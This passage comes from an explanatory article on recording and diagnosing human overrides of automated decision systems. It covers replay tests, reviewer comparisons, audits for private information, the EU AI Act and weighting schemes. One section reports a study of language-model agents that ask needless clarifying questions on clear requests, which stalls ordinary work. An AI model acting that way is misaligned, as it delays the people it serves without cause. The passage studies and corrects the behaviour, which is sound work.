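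At that volume, it makes more sense to ask for a reason on a random 1% of overrides and leave an optional comment box on the rest. The sample would still produce about 8,300 reasons and take 23 hours of work. The comment box takes no time unless someone chooses to write in it, and the Boston comments averaged only 25 characters. Aaron and colleagues' hospital group dropped the classifier and now emails every comment from the past 24 hours to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted.

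Requiring reviewers to give a reason for an override can also change their decision. If an override requires a typed explanation and an approval requires one click, a busy reviewer has an incentive to approve. The approval rate may then rise even if the system hasn't improved. Also asking for reasons after a random sample of approvals would make the effort more equal, and it might reveal when a reviewer approved without reading.

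### A judgement before the proposal appears

An approval shows that the reviewer accepted the system's answer, but not whether she would have reached it alone. A company can find out by asking her to record her own decision before showing her the system's answer.

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 claims that the system proposes to refuse. On her own, she would refuse 65 and pay 35. After seeing the proposals, she changes 15 of those payments to refusals. An ordinary log would show that she approved 80 of the system's proposals and rejected 20. If the log also included her first judgements, it would show that she had originally decided to pay 15 of the 80 claims she refused. The system may have pointed out something she missed in those 15, or she may have deferred to it. Checking the claims would help to show which.

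The reviewer's first judgement must stay fixed once she has entered it. Recording this judgement adds work, so doing it for a random sample of cases is usually enough. Forming a view first didn't improve physicians' performance in the heart-sound trial, so this step is better justified as a way to collect evidence than as a cure for automation bias.

CHAP's "shadow" mode logs the system's output without showing it to anyone, so it can't influence people's decisions. This mode suits a new system that isn't ready for use, but it can't show how reviewers would respond to the system's proposals.

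### A second review that includes approvals

A second reviewer can catch mistakes that the first one doesn't know about. Over the month, the refund shop's reviewers reversed 60 refusals and confirmed 140. Suppose a second reviewer checks a random 24 of the reversals and finds 2 mistakes, then checks a random 35 of the confirmations and finds 3. Scaled up, that suggests the shop wrongly paid 5 customers and wrongly refused 12.

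If the shop had checked only the reversals, it would have missed the larger group and underestimated the system's failures. The manager's review found that 55 of the 200 proposed refusals were wrong, and the estimated 12 unjust confirmations would bring this to 67. With only 3 mistakes in a sample of 35, the true number of unjust confirmations could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 32, but a rough estimate is better than assuming that every confirmation was right. The record should note each case's chance of being sampled, since the shop needs it for this calculation.

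The second reviewer should see the phone notes and everything else the first reviewer knew, but not her decision or her reason. He would mark her well-informed reversals as mistakes if he didn't have the notes, and he might simply agree with her decision if he saw it.

In the study of "Inaccurate warning" overrides, a pharmacist and a research assistant independently assessed each case, and a physician settled any disagreement. The two agreed 94% of the time (a kappa of 0.87), though they had the same training and criteria. They assessed only overrides, so they couldn't find alerts that clinicians had been wrong to follow.

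### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (2024) sets rules for high-risk systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A shop's refund system would probably fall outside them. Four articles matter most for overrides:

- Article 12 requires that a system can automatically log events over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
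- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system disregard, override or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.
- Article 15 covers systems that keep learning after release. Developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops.
- Article 26 tells organisations that use a system to assign oversight to competent people with the training and authority for it. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

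None of these articles requires a reviewer to record a reason for an override. Article 12 doesn't list overrides as events that every system must log, although it would be hard to monitor a system properly without logging them. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. For these systems, the log must identify the people who verified a result. Two people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

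Article 86 is a less direct reason to record why a reviewer overrode the system. It lets people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank would struggle to explain a loan decision if the loan officer had overridden the score without recording why. Shahid and colleagues say that CHAP records can support this kind of accountability, but that each organisation and its regulators must decide whether the records are enough.

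The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, delayed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

Six months, the legal minimum, is a short time to keep a log that engineers want to learn from. Many borrowers who default do so long after that, so a bank that deleted its logs at six months would lose the original inputs before it knew which overrides were right. Keeping everything for years creates a privacy problem that CHAP hasn't fully solved, because its log is permanent and EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Shahid and colleagues recommend keeping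 sensitive details in separate encrypted storage and putting only a reference to them in the log.

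## Finding the cause of an override

If the log records the system's input, its version and the reviewer's action, an engineer can test possible causes of an override. The least demanding test needs only one case and a few minutes of computing. Others need hundreds of cases with known outcomes, or access to the model's internals.

### Replaying the case with one change

In a replay, the engineer runs the system again on the saved input with one thing changed. For the kettle claim, she would load model 3.2 with the refund policy of 1 February and first run the original input unchanged. This should reproduce the proposed refusal and the 72% estimate. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete and she can learn little from a replay. If it does, she adds the phone call of 5 March and runs the system again. If the estimate drops to 15% and the system proposes a refund, the missing call is a plausible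 cause of the override.

She can test a rule or a limit in the same way. Suppose she replays all 60 of the month's reversals three times, and counts how often the system now proposes a refund:

| Change | Proposals that change |
|---|---|
| Add the phone notes | 20 |
| Add the contract for business customers | 14 |
| Raise the limit from 50% to 60% | 19 |

The three counts add up to 53, but only 40 of the 60 proposals changed, because for some claims more than one change was enough. Replay shows what would have changed the system's proposal, but the reviewer may have had a different reason for overriding it. She might have paid a business customer because of the contract without ever opening the phone notes.

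To choose between explanations, it helps to replay the confirmed refusals too. If the higher limit also turned 30 of the 140 confirmed refusals into refunds, reviewers evidently don't pay every claim in that range, so the limit is a poor explanation of their decisions. Another useful test is to add something irrelevant, such as a call about delivery times. If that also changes the proposal, the system is reacting to the fact that there was a call, not to what the customer said.

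If adding a fact doesn't change the system's decision, that fact may still have been the reviewer's reason for the override. The system may have given it too little weight, which would be a system error, or may have no way to use it. For example, a statistical model with a fixed list of inputs can't use a phone note, so the engineer would have to train a new version that can, and that version could differ from the old one in other ways.

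Finding the cause is also harder with language models because they can answer the same input differently each time. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to deal with this when diagnosing failures of AI agents on long tasks. The method keeps all of the agent's earlier steps fixed, edits only what the model can see at one decision, and compares several answers to the original and edited inputs. It doesn't rerun the rest of the task, which might go differently for unrelated reasons. If the refund system refused the claim in 18 of 20 runs without the phone note and in 5 of 20 with it, the note clearly matters. A change from 13 refusals to 11 could easily be chance.

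Li and colleagues also divide information failures into four types: missing, degraded, buried and polluted. In the refund shop, the phone note might never have reached the model, a summary might have dropped the detail about the switch, the note might have been buried in 40 pages of order history, or an outdated note might have misled the model. Each type suggests a different edit to test by replay. Their full method, which also rewrites how the agent handles information, raised one model's score on 113 software tasks from 64.6% to 71.7% after two rounds. That score measures the whole method, so it doesn't show how often replay identified the right cause. None of the failures came from human overrides.

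*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports a clearer success for replay. The study used small agents that could either act on a request or ask a question about it. In 45% to 67% of episodes, an agent asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again. This happened because the software around the agents hadn't shown them their own earlier question, although it looked like a fault in the models. When the researchers added the earlier question, the repeated questions disappeared in both models tested. Retraining could have taught the agents never to ask twice, even when a second question was justified.

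The repeated questions later returned for a different reason. When Zavattari and colleagues trained one model on corrections for another fault, it began to repeat questions even though it could now see the earlier question. An engineer who relied on the first diagnosis and skipped the replay would have looked for the wrong cause.

### Comparing reviewers

A comparison of reviewers can show whether a pattern of overrides comes from one person or from everybody. It needs the reviewers' identities and some assurance that they handled similar cases. Random assignment provides this. Without it, raw rates can mislead badly, as in this example of two reviewers who each see 100 proposed refusals:

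| | Business claims | Reversed | Private claims | Reversed | Total reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 80 | 48 | 20 | 2 | 50 |
| Second reviewer | 20 | 12 | 80 | 8 | 20 |

Both reviewers reverse 60% of refusals to business customers and 10% of the others, although the first seems far more lenient overall. Comparing the reviewers separately for each customer type removes the difference here because the shop records who is a business customer. That comparison wouldn't help if the first reviewer also received the angriest callers and nobody recorded that.

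Most organisations send each case to only one reviewer, so they can't directly measure how often reviewers agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate agreement by training a model to predict the experts' decisions from the recorded facts. Suppose the model gives certain calls to a child maltreatment hotline at least a 95% chance of being investigated, and experts do investigate about that share of them. If the hotline assigns calls to experts at random, this means that the experts agree with one another about such calls. A less confident prediction doesn't show that they disagree, because the model may just be bad at predicting their decisions.

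Hotlines don't assign calls at random, since workers on different shifts hear different kinds of call. Suppose 200 calls look alike in the records. One night worker took 190 of them and investigated every one, while several day workers took the other 10 and investigated 2. The model would predict an investigation with 96% confidence, but that figure would mostly reflect the night worker's decisions.

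To catch this, De-Arteaga and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They accept a case as consistent if the influence is spread across many experts whose decisions shift the prediction in the same direction, or if no expert has a noticeable influence.

Consistency helps identify the cause of an override because consistent decisions can't depend much on facts outside the record. A reviewer who acts on information from phone calls will pay some claims and refuse others that look identical to the system, so the record alone can't predict her decisions with 95% confidence. If reviewers do reverse a kind of proposal that predictably, the likelier causes are a system error, a misplaced limit or a rule tied to something in the record, though a bias shared by all the reviewers would produce the same pattern.

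### When agreement rests on a shared bias

De-Arteaga and colleagues developed their method for training models. They tested it using records from a hospital emergency department and 20 simulated experts, biased in various ways, who decided which patients needed priority. One model learned only from recorded outcomes. Another learned from the experts' decisions where they seemed consistent and from outcomes elsewhere. The table gives each model's AUC for identifying the patients who really needed priority.

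| Simulated bias | Outcomes only | Outcomes and consistent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts wrongly deny priority to 80% of the women who need it | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and denies them all priority | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method handled the first three biases. In the second, for example, every expert was biased, but their decisions about women weren't predictable enough to pass the 95% test, so the model didn't learn from them. But in the last, the experts agreed perfectly and the model copied their bias.

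Decisions alone can't show whether experts agree because they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the gap between groups changes when a model starts to learn from the experts. The gap between women and men moved by 59 percentage points in the failed case, and by 10 to 21 points in the other three. A large shift is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias, because outcomes can be biased too, and learning from experts might correct that bias. Singh and colleagues recommend comparing the model with clinical guidelines, other sites and patient outcomes, all of which come from outside the group whose agreement is in question.

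In real data from a child maltreatment hotline, the method found high-risk cases that the workers recognised but the outcome label (removal from the home) missed. Learning from the workers' consistent decisions improved the model's precision on those cases.

### A test for private information

Reviewers who act on phone notes and reviewers who give in at random can reverse the same number of refusals. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that can tell them apart if the outcomes are known. It asks whether people's decisions carry information about the outcome that the recorded inputs don't contain. The steps are simple:

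1. Find pairs of cases with identical recorded inputs.
2. Count the errors in the human decisions on those cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap its two decisions if the coin lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and calculate how often the swapped decisions do better than the real ones. A tie counts as better half of the time.

The last step in effect gives the p-value, the chance that people with no private information would have done this well. If they knew only what was in the record, the two cases in a pair looked the same to them, so swapping the decisions shouldn't matter. If swapping usually makes the decisions worse, they must have known something that wasn't in the record.

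Suppose the refund shop finds 20 pairs of claims with identical records, and a courier establishes the truth about all 40. A swap changes the number of errors only if the reviewers paid one claim and refused the other, and only one of the two customers was honest. Say that 8 pairs meet both conditions, and that in 7 of them the reviewers paid the honest customer. Random swapping would get all 8 pairs right with probability 1/256 and exactly 7 right with probability 8/256. Counting half of the ties gives

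p = (1 + 4) / 256 ≈ 0.02

Reviewers who knew nothing beyond the record would rarely do this well. (A stricter convention counts ties in full and gives 9/256, or about 0.035.)

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals often assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would die within 30 days, need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, or return within 30 days of being sent home.

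By that standard, the physicians did rather badly. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients had one of those outcomes, and 55% of their decisions were right. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and would have admitted 98% of the patients who had one of those outcomes, compared with 99% for the physicians.

Yet the physicians did have information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2 (p < 0.001). With only the 100 closest pairs, the counts were 5 and 1 (p = 0.061), so the test needs a lot of data when most decisions are the same. An engineer who compared only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the physicians' judgement added nothing.

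The test can't identify the private information. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and aren't part of the score, but the physicians may have noticed something else. The test also can't show which decisions relied on the information. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, a swap would not have changed the number of errors, often because the physicians had admitted both patients.

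I think the test is most useful for override logs when an engineer runs it twice, first on pairs of claims that got the same estimate from the system, then on pairs with identical inputs. If the reviewers beat chance both times, they probably know something the system never receives. If they beat chance only the first time, the system may have received the relevant facts and used them badly, which would be a system error. However, the second run usually has fewer pairs, so it may fail to detect private information the reviewers have.

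The test needs outcomes after both decisions, so it can't be used on many logs with selective labels. It also assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome. This holds for refunds, since paying one doesn't affect whether the claim was honest, but it can fail for hospital admissions, since admitting a patient can prevent a death. Systems with more inputs also have fewer pairs of cases with identical inputs. Pairing similar cases instead can produce a false positive, because reviewers may have responded to a recorded difference between them.

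Combining sites can also produce a false positive. Suppose one branch of the shop has more honest customers and also pays more readily. If many pairs contain one claim from each branch, swapping will look harmful even if no reviewer knew anything about individual customers. Both claims in a pair should therefore come from the same branch.

### Corrections that fit no known reason

When the outcome is unknown, an engineer can still check whether any reason the system can represent would explain the override. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built this check into a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The robot carries cups from a shelf to a table, and a person can push the arm to change its path or guide it through the whole movement. The robot can represent three things the person might care about: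 moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop.

A person might want the cup kept away from their own body, which is not one of those three. The usual methods would still fit the person's movements with the best combination of the three, and the result might wrongly indicate that the person is worried about the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues have the robot also estimate β, which measures how reliably people choose what is best by their own standards. Most methods fix β in advance. Their robot calculates how well each combination of goals explains the person's input at each level of β. If one combination fits well, it gets a high β. If none fits, they all get a low β, which means the person's behaviour looks almost random under every combination.

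In one illustration, a computer generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, and the robot identified that goal with the highest available β. When a real person demonstrated the same goal less precisely, the robot still identified it, but with a lower β. When the computer generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, the robot's belief spread over all the combinations at the lowest values of β.

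A shop that reviews refund claims could use the same idea. Suppose it lists three possible reasons for paying a claim: the item is cheap, the customer is loyal, or the purchase is recent. If the decision that a reason favors scores one point higher than the alternative, a reviewer makes that decision with probability 1/(1 + e^−β), where β measures how closely the reviewer's decisions follow the reason. A reason that matches 95 of 100 decisions has a β of about 2.9, while one that matches 52 has a β of about 0.08. If all three reasons have a β near zero, the shop's list probably lacks something important, such as faults that customers report by phone.

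When its confidence is low, the robot can ask the person what they want or ignore the correction. Ignoring it at least keeps the robot from learning something false. For an override log, asking seems much better, because corrections that fit no known reason are the most likely to reveal a missing fact or rule.

Low confidence doesn't show that a reason is missing, however, since the decisions of a careless reviewer who pays at random wouldn't fit any reason on the list either. The opposite mistake, concluding that no reason is missing when one is, is harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a correction fairly well with the goals it has and attribute the remaining mismatch to slight human error. A longer list of possible goals makes this mistake more likely, because almost any single correction will then fit one of them. Only many varied corrections can reveal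 that no goal on the list explains them all. Bobu and colleagues tested only arm movements with a few possible goals, so it's unclear how well the method would work with a language model, which can represent far more.

### Estimating the cause from several clues

The classifier that Singh and colleagues propose for their five causes would base its probabilities on four kinds of evidence:

- The action the clinician took instead. A different drug of the same class suggests missing context or a difference of judgement. A completely different course, such as a referral, suggests a protocol or a lack of skill.
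- The clinician's past overrides. If a clinician rejects nearly every proposal in one area of medicine, lack of skill is more likely. If the overrides depend on the patient, context or judgement is.
- Other clinicians' responses. If 85% of highly skilled clinicians accept a proposal that this one rejects, that also suggests a lack of skill.
- Any stated reason, such as "not comfortable initiating", which is direct evidence but often unreliable.

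How much a clue helps depends on which causes the engineer is trying to tell apart. Suppose the inexperienced nurse practitioner refers a patient to a cardiologist, and the engineer considers lack of skill and a clinic protocol equally likely causes. His history of referring every such patient doesn't help, because either cause would produce it. But his experienced colleagues at the same clinic start the drug themselves. If the engineer would expect them to do so 80% of the time when the cause is lack of skill, and 10% of the time when it is a protocol (perhaps because staff ignore it), the odds become 8 to 1 in favor of lack of skill, and its probability rises from 50% to 89%.

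The method for estimating those percentages is circular. To compare clinicians, the classifier uses the capability model's estimates of who is skilled and the reward model's estimates of which action is best. But the reward model weights each override using the classifier's output, and the capability model estimates a clinician's skill from how well the reward model predicts their behaviour.

An early mistake could therefore prevent its own correction. Suppose the reward model scores a drug too highly, and a new clinician rejects it for good reasons. Her decisions don't match the model's predictions, so her estimated skill falls. The classifier then attributes her overrides to a lack of skill, the reward model gives them less weight, and the drug keeps its high score.

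Singh and colleagues haven't shown that the three models settle on a stable answer, or that such an answer would be right. They suggest updating the classifier less often than the other two models, and starting it with stated reasons and hand-labelled examples. They also suggest testing the reward model on separate cases with known outcomes, and starting again if the actions it scores highly are associated with worse results. This test is the most important of these measures because it's the only one that doesn't depend on the clinicians' judgements.

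A clinic could also test the classifier by interviewing clinicians about, say, 200 randomly chosen overrides soon after they happen, and comparing the causes it finds with the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives some overrides a 60% chance of being caused by missing context, about 60% of them should turn out to have that cause. The interviews won't always find the true cause, but they would at least show if the classifier gives high probabilities to the wrong causes.

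### Looking inside the model

An engineer may know that an override corrected a system error without knowing what kind of error it was. The system may have misread the situation, or read it correctly and chosen the wrong action. Zavattari and colleagues tried to distinguish these two errors by examining the internal activations of language models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

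Each of their test requests came with a workspace of three items. If the request is "Ship the Sam draft now" and the workspace has one draft for Sam, the agent should act. If there are two, it should ask which one. They focused on needless questions about clear requests. Their method requires models that sometimes ask needless questions and sometimes act directly, and only five of the 13 model families they considered did both. Four of these asked about 84% to 90% of the time when the request was clear, and the fifth, Phi-4, asked 36% of the time.

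For each model, the researchers trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on its activations. One estimated whether the request was ambiguous, and the other whether the model was about to ask a question. In four model families, the first probe classified the request as clear even when the model went on to ask. Negative readings mean "clear", and for one of these families, Qwen, the average was −2.2 before needless questions and −2.7 before direct actions. For Phi-4, the averages were −12 and −41, so the reading was much less firm before needless questions.

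A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. Pushing the ambiguity reading firmly towards "clear" prevented at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma, the only two families they tested this way. Pushing the activations from "ask" towards "act", along the direction the second probe found, turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions across the five families.

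These results suggest that better training in recognising ambiguity might help Phi-4, but not the other four, which already recognise it. The evidence for the misreading group is thin because it comes from only one family. Even Phi-4's average reading before a needless question was on the "clear" side, so "less certain" may describe it better than "misread".

Knowing where the fault arose didn't reliably lead to a better repair, either. The researchers trained each model on the overseer's corrections in two ways, changing either all of its layers or only those involved in the decision to ask. The narrower training met all their criteria on every run only in Qwen. In the other four families, training all the layers passed 9 of 10 runs, while the narrower training usually failed, sometimes because the model stopped asking questions. The researchers had written down two rules in advance to predict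 which method would work, and both were wrong.

The interventions also came from a fixed rule with access to the right answer, not from a real override log, although two human annotators (one of them an author) largely agreed with the rule's decisions. To use the method, an engineer would need hundreds of requests already known to be clear or unclear. She would also need access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model from another provider usually lack.

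### Which procedure separates which causes

| Procedure | Data needed beyond proposals and responses | Causes it helps to separate | What it can still confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Saved inputs, system version, the missing fact or rule | Missing context, an unencoded rule and a misplaced limit | Several changes that would each alter the proposal |
| Reviewer comparison | Reviewer identities, similar or randomly assigned cases | One person's habit, limit or lack of skill from a cause that all reviewers share | Shared knowledge and shared bias |
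| Private-information test | Matched cases, outcomes after both decisions | Missing context from arbitrary reversals, and from system error if run twice | Private information and differences between sites |
| Check for unexplained corrections | A list of possible reasons, many varied corrections | Reasons the system can represent from those it can't | A missing reason and a careless reviewer |
| Cause classifier | Alternative actions, reviewer histories, stated reasons, some hand-labelled cases | Context, judgement, workflow, protocol and capability, as probabilities | A lack of skill and justified disagreement with a wrong model |
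| Inspection of activations | Access to the model, cases with known answers | Misreading a situation from reading it correctly and acting wrongly | Information that a probe can detect and information that the model uses |

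## Updating the system and checking what it learned

Once the manager of the refund shop knows why reviewers reversed each of the 60 refusals they overturned that month, she can fix each cause separately. It would take less work to retrain the model on all 60 reversals as corrected labels, along with the 140 refusals that reviewers confirmed.

### The 60 reversals, repaired or retrained

An engineer first fixes the 15 system errors by correcting how the system reads the courier's records. The 20 claims with phone notes need a new version of the model, because the old one has no input for notes. The contract behind 8 of the reversals becomes a written rule that applies regardless of the model's estimate.

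The limit is reviewed last because the other repairs can change the estimates it applies to. If a phone note lowers a claim's estimate from 55% to 10%, that claim no longer helps show whether 50% is the right limit. The 5 claims that reviewers got wrong go into the training data as refusals, because they should have been refused.

To compare the two approaches, suppose the next month brings the same 200 claims. Three assumptions keep the sums simple:

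- The 20 claims with phone notes look the same to the old system as 60 others that reviewers refused.
- Reviewers paid every claim with an estimate between 50% and 60%.
- Ten of the orders were large. Eight came from the customers with a contract, and reviewers refused the other two.

| Cause | Claims | After separate repairs | After retraining on all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 15 | Refund, correctly | Refund, correctly |
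| Missing context | 20 | Refund, correctly | Still refused, because the model learns a refund rate of 25% for all 80 lookalikes |
| Misplaced limit | 12 | Refund, with the estimates unchanged | Refund, but the estimates are now far too low |
| Unencoded rule | 8 | Refund, correctly | Refund, along with 2 large orders that have no contract |
| Reviewer mistake | 5 | Refused, correctly | Refused, correctly, if the slips were scattered |

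The separate repairs correct all 55 wrong refusals. Retraining corrects 35 and adds 2 wrong refunds, which leaves 22 wrong proposals. (Both counts leave out the dozen or so unjust refusals that reviewers confirmed.)

The override rate makes retraining look better than it is. The retrained system proposes 163 refusals, and reviewers reverse 25 of them. These are the 20 with phone notes and the same 5 that reviewers reversed by mistake before, if they repeat those mistakes. The override rate therefore falls from 30% to about 15%. The repaired system proposes 145 refusals, and reviewers reverse 5, or about 3%.

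The comparison assumes that the repairs work perfectly, so it overstates their benefit a little. Staff may write poor phone notes, or the new model may give the notes too little weight. Repairs also take longer, since a feed of phone notes could need months of work. Until it is ready, the shop can keep sending the 80 lookalike claims to reviewers, who can read the notes themselves.

### When nobody is sure of the cause

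Most organisations won't have a manager who can determine the cause of every override. When the cause is uncertain, they can give the override less weight in training, hold it back, or ask the reviewer why they made it.

Singh and colleagues prefer to weight overrides by type. A judgement override counts fully towards the reward model, a capability override counts for less, and a workflow override doesn't count. When the classifier is unsure of the type, its uncertainty carries over into training. One simple way to do this is to weight each override by the probability that it shows a system error.

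Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 similar overrides a 40% chance of correcting a system error and a 60% chance of reflecting missing context. If each override is weighted by its chance of correcting an error, the 100 overrides count as 40 corrections. This is right on average if the overrides have separate causes and about 40 of them do correct errors. But similar overrides often share a single cause, in which case the right total is either 100 or 0, not 40.

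For a cluster like that, asking the reviewers is much better. The engineer could pick 10 of the 100 cases at random and interview the people who reviewed them. If all 10 have the same cause, she can be 95% confident that it explains at least 74 of the 100, since a smaller share would produce ten out of ten less than 5% of the time. She doesn't need to ask if every likely cause calls for the same fix.

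Holding overrides back makes sense when better evidence is coming. In the kettle claim, the workshop confirmed the fault less than two weeks after the customer asked for a refund. But an engineer who removes only the uncertain overrides will bias the remaining data. If she holds back the 20 reversals among the 80 lookalike claims and trains on the 60 confirmations, the model learns that such claims never deserve a refund. To avoid this, she has to hold back the 60 confirmations too.

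### Weighting reviewers by capability

Singh and colleagues also weight each response by the skill of the clinician who made it. Every clinician has an estimated capability between 0 and 1 in each area of medicine, which can change over time. The weight of a response is

weight = β₀ + β₁ × capability

where β₀ is a minimum that everyone gets and β₁ sets how much capability adds.

Nobody knows the capabilities in advance, so the scheme estimates them alongside the value of each action. The reward model scores how good an action is for a given patient under a given payment contract. The capability model estimates how reliable each clinician is. They take turns:

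1. Keep the reward model fixed. Raise a clinician's capability if the reward model predicts her responses well, and lower it if it doesn't.
2. Keep the capabilities fixed. Retrain the reward model on everyone's responses, using the weights.
3. Repeat.

Singh and colleagues suggest updating the capability estimates weekly and the reward model monthly, and re-estimating both together every quarter. The method needs clinicians of differing skill, because if all of them were equally capable, the capability model could learn nothing from their responses.

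The purpose is to prevent suppression bias, so it's worth checking whether the weights are strong enough. In the heart-drug example, 35 of 50 clinicians reject the drug and 15 accept it. Singh and colleagues put the capability of the low-skilled group at about 0.2. Suppose the 15 who accept have a capability of 0.9, and the weight simply multiplies each response's contribution to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The acceptances then outweigh the rejections only if

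15 × (β₀ + 0.9β₁) > 35 × (β₀ + 0.2β₁)

This simplifies to 6.5β₁ > 20β₀, so β₁ has to be more than about 3.1 times β₀.

| β₁ / β₀ | Weight of the 15 acceptances | Weight of the 35 rejections | Score of the drug relative to referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 35 | −0.85 |
| 1 | 28.5 | 42 | −0.39 |
| 5 | 82.5 | 70 | +0.16 |
| Very large | 13.5 for every 7 of rejections | 7 | At most +0.66 |

Singh and colleagues call their framework robust to suppression bias "by construction", but they give no values for β₀ and β₁. With the two equal, the system would still rank the drug below referral. (They also use the weight inside the Bradley-Terry formula, where it multiplies the difference in scores. If it did both jobs at once, a ratio of about 0.9 would be enough.)

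The formula has a deeper problem with unskilled clinicians. A low weight represents random choice, so the formula predicts that even the least capable clinician will pick the better action at least half of the time. But in Singh and colleagues' illustration, early-career nurse practitioners reject the right drug 80% of the time because they consistently avoid something they haven't been trained to do. The formula can't predict that rejection rate with any positive weight.

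### How the estimates can go wrong

The capability model measures agreement with the reward model, which isn't the same as skill. For example, a clinician always asks her patients whether they are taking their tablets. The reward model predicts that she will approve 100 proposals, but she rejects 30 because those patients told her something that isn't in the chart. A colleague who approves all 100 without reading them would get a higher capability score.

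If capability is the share of a person's responses that the reward model predicts, hers is 0.7 and his is 1. With β₀ at 1 and β₁ at 5, her responses get a weight of 4.5 and his get 6. Her 30 rejections are probably the most useful records in the log, but the scheme gives them less weight than his clicks. The classifier should label them as context overrides, but her low capability estimate makes it more likely to attribute them to a lack of skill.

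The starting point matters just as much. Suppose the scheme first counts all 50 clinicians equally. Rejections outnumber acceptances 35 to 15, so the reward model scores the drug 0.85 below referral. In the next round, the scheme rates the 35 clinicians who rejected the drug as more capable because the reward model predicts their choices well. If they get a capability of 0.9 and the other 15 get 0.2, then with the same β values the rejections have a total weight of 192.5 and the acceptances 30. The drug's score relative to referral drops from −0.85 to −1.86, so the weighting has strengthened the original mistake.

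If the scheme instead gives the 15 experienced clinicians a starting capability of 0.9, the drug wins by 82.5 to 70, and the next round confirms that they are more capable. The same 50 responses therefore support opposite conclusions. Even with the right starting capabilities, the drug loses the first round if β₁ is less than 3.1 times β₀, and the scheme then marks the experienced clinicians down for approving it.

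Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and offer two safeguards. During a system's first four to eight weeks, its proposals come from clinical guidelines, and the initial estimate of each clinician's capability is based on credentials, experience and specialty. But they also weight all overrides equally during this period and let new data quickly replace the initial estimates. If the first reward model is trained on these overrides, it will start with the majority's view.

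The stronger safeguard is to check the finished reward model against patients' outcomes in cases kept out of training. If the actions it scores highest are associated with worse outcomes, the engineers discard it and start again with firmer assumptions about who is capable. This could catch the error about the heart drug, since some patients would be hospitalized while waiting for a cardiologist.

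Outcome data could also mislead. If clinicians refer their sickest patients, bad outcomes will follow referral even when it was the right decision. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing patients who were about equally likely to be referred. Singh and colleagues say such methods are necessary but don't develop them. Patients who change insurer or get treatment elsewhere may also disappear from the records.

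Nobody outside the project can yet judge how well any of this works, because Singh and colleagues haven't published their validation, and their experience comes from a single deployment. They also have a commercial interest, since they work at a company called Altitude and their paper argues that a platform that records overrides from its first day builds a growing lead. The paper also urges policymakers to expand the outcome-based payment contracts that the scheme relies on.

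As a simpler minimum, they suggest weighting responses by a stand-in for skill, such as credentials or past performance, and watching whether proposals drift towards easier actions. A clinic that based the weights only on credentials would avoid the loop altogether, because clinicians wouldn't lose influence by disagreeing with the model. It would still be exposed to any bias that the experienced clinicians share.

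### The warehouse experiment

A company can also learn from overrides by predicting them and adjusting its advice accordingly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, tried this in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Packers were given a box for each order by an algorithm designed to minimize wasted space, and they departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to a lecture on the study, *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023), about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer when packers switched.

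Sun and colleagues found two kinds of reason why packers departed from the algorithm's choice of box. Some packers had information the algorithm lacked. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) explains that the algorithm didn't account for whether an item could be folded or squashed, so packers could sometimes fit an order into a smaller box than it proposed. Other packers couldn't or didn't want to follow a complicated instruction exactly, because fitting many odd shapes into a tight box is hard and using a larger one saves effort.

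Sun and colleagues redesigned the advice to address the second cause. They trained a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and the new algorithm proposed a larger box for those orders from the start. For two weeks in 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the new or old algorithm. The experiment involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages.

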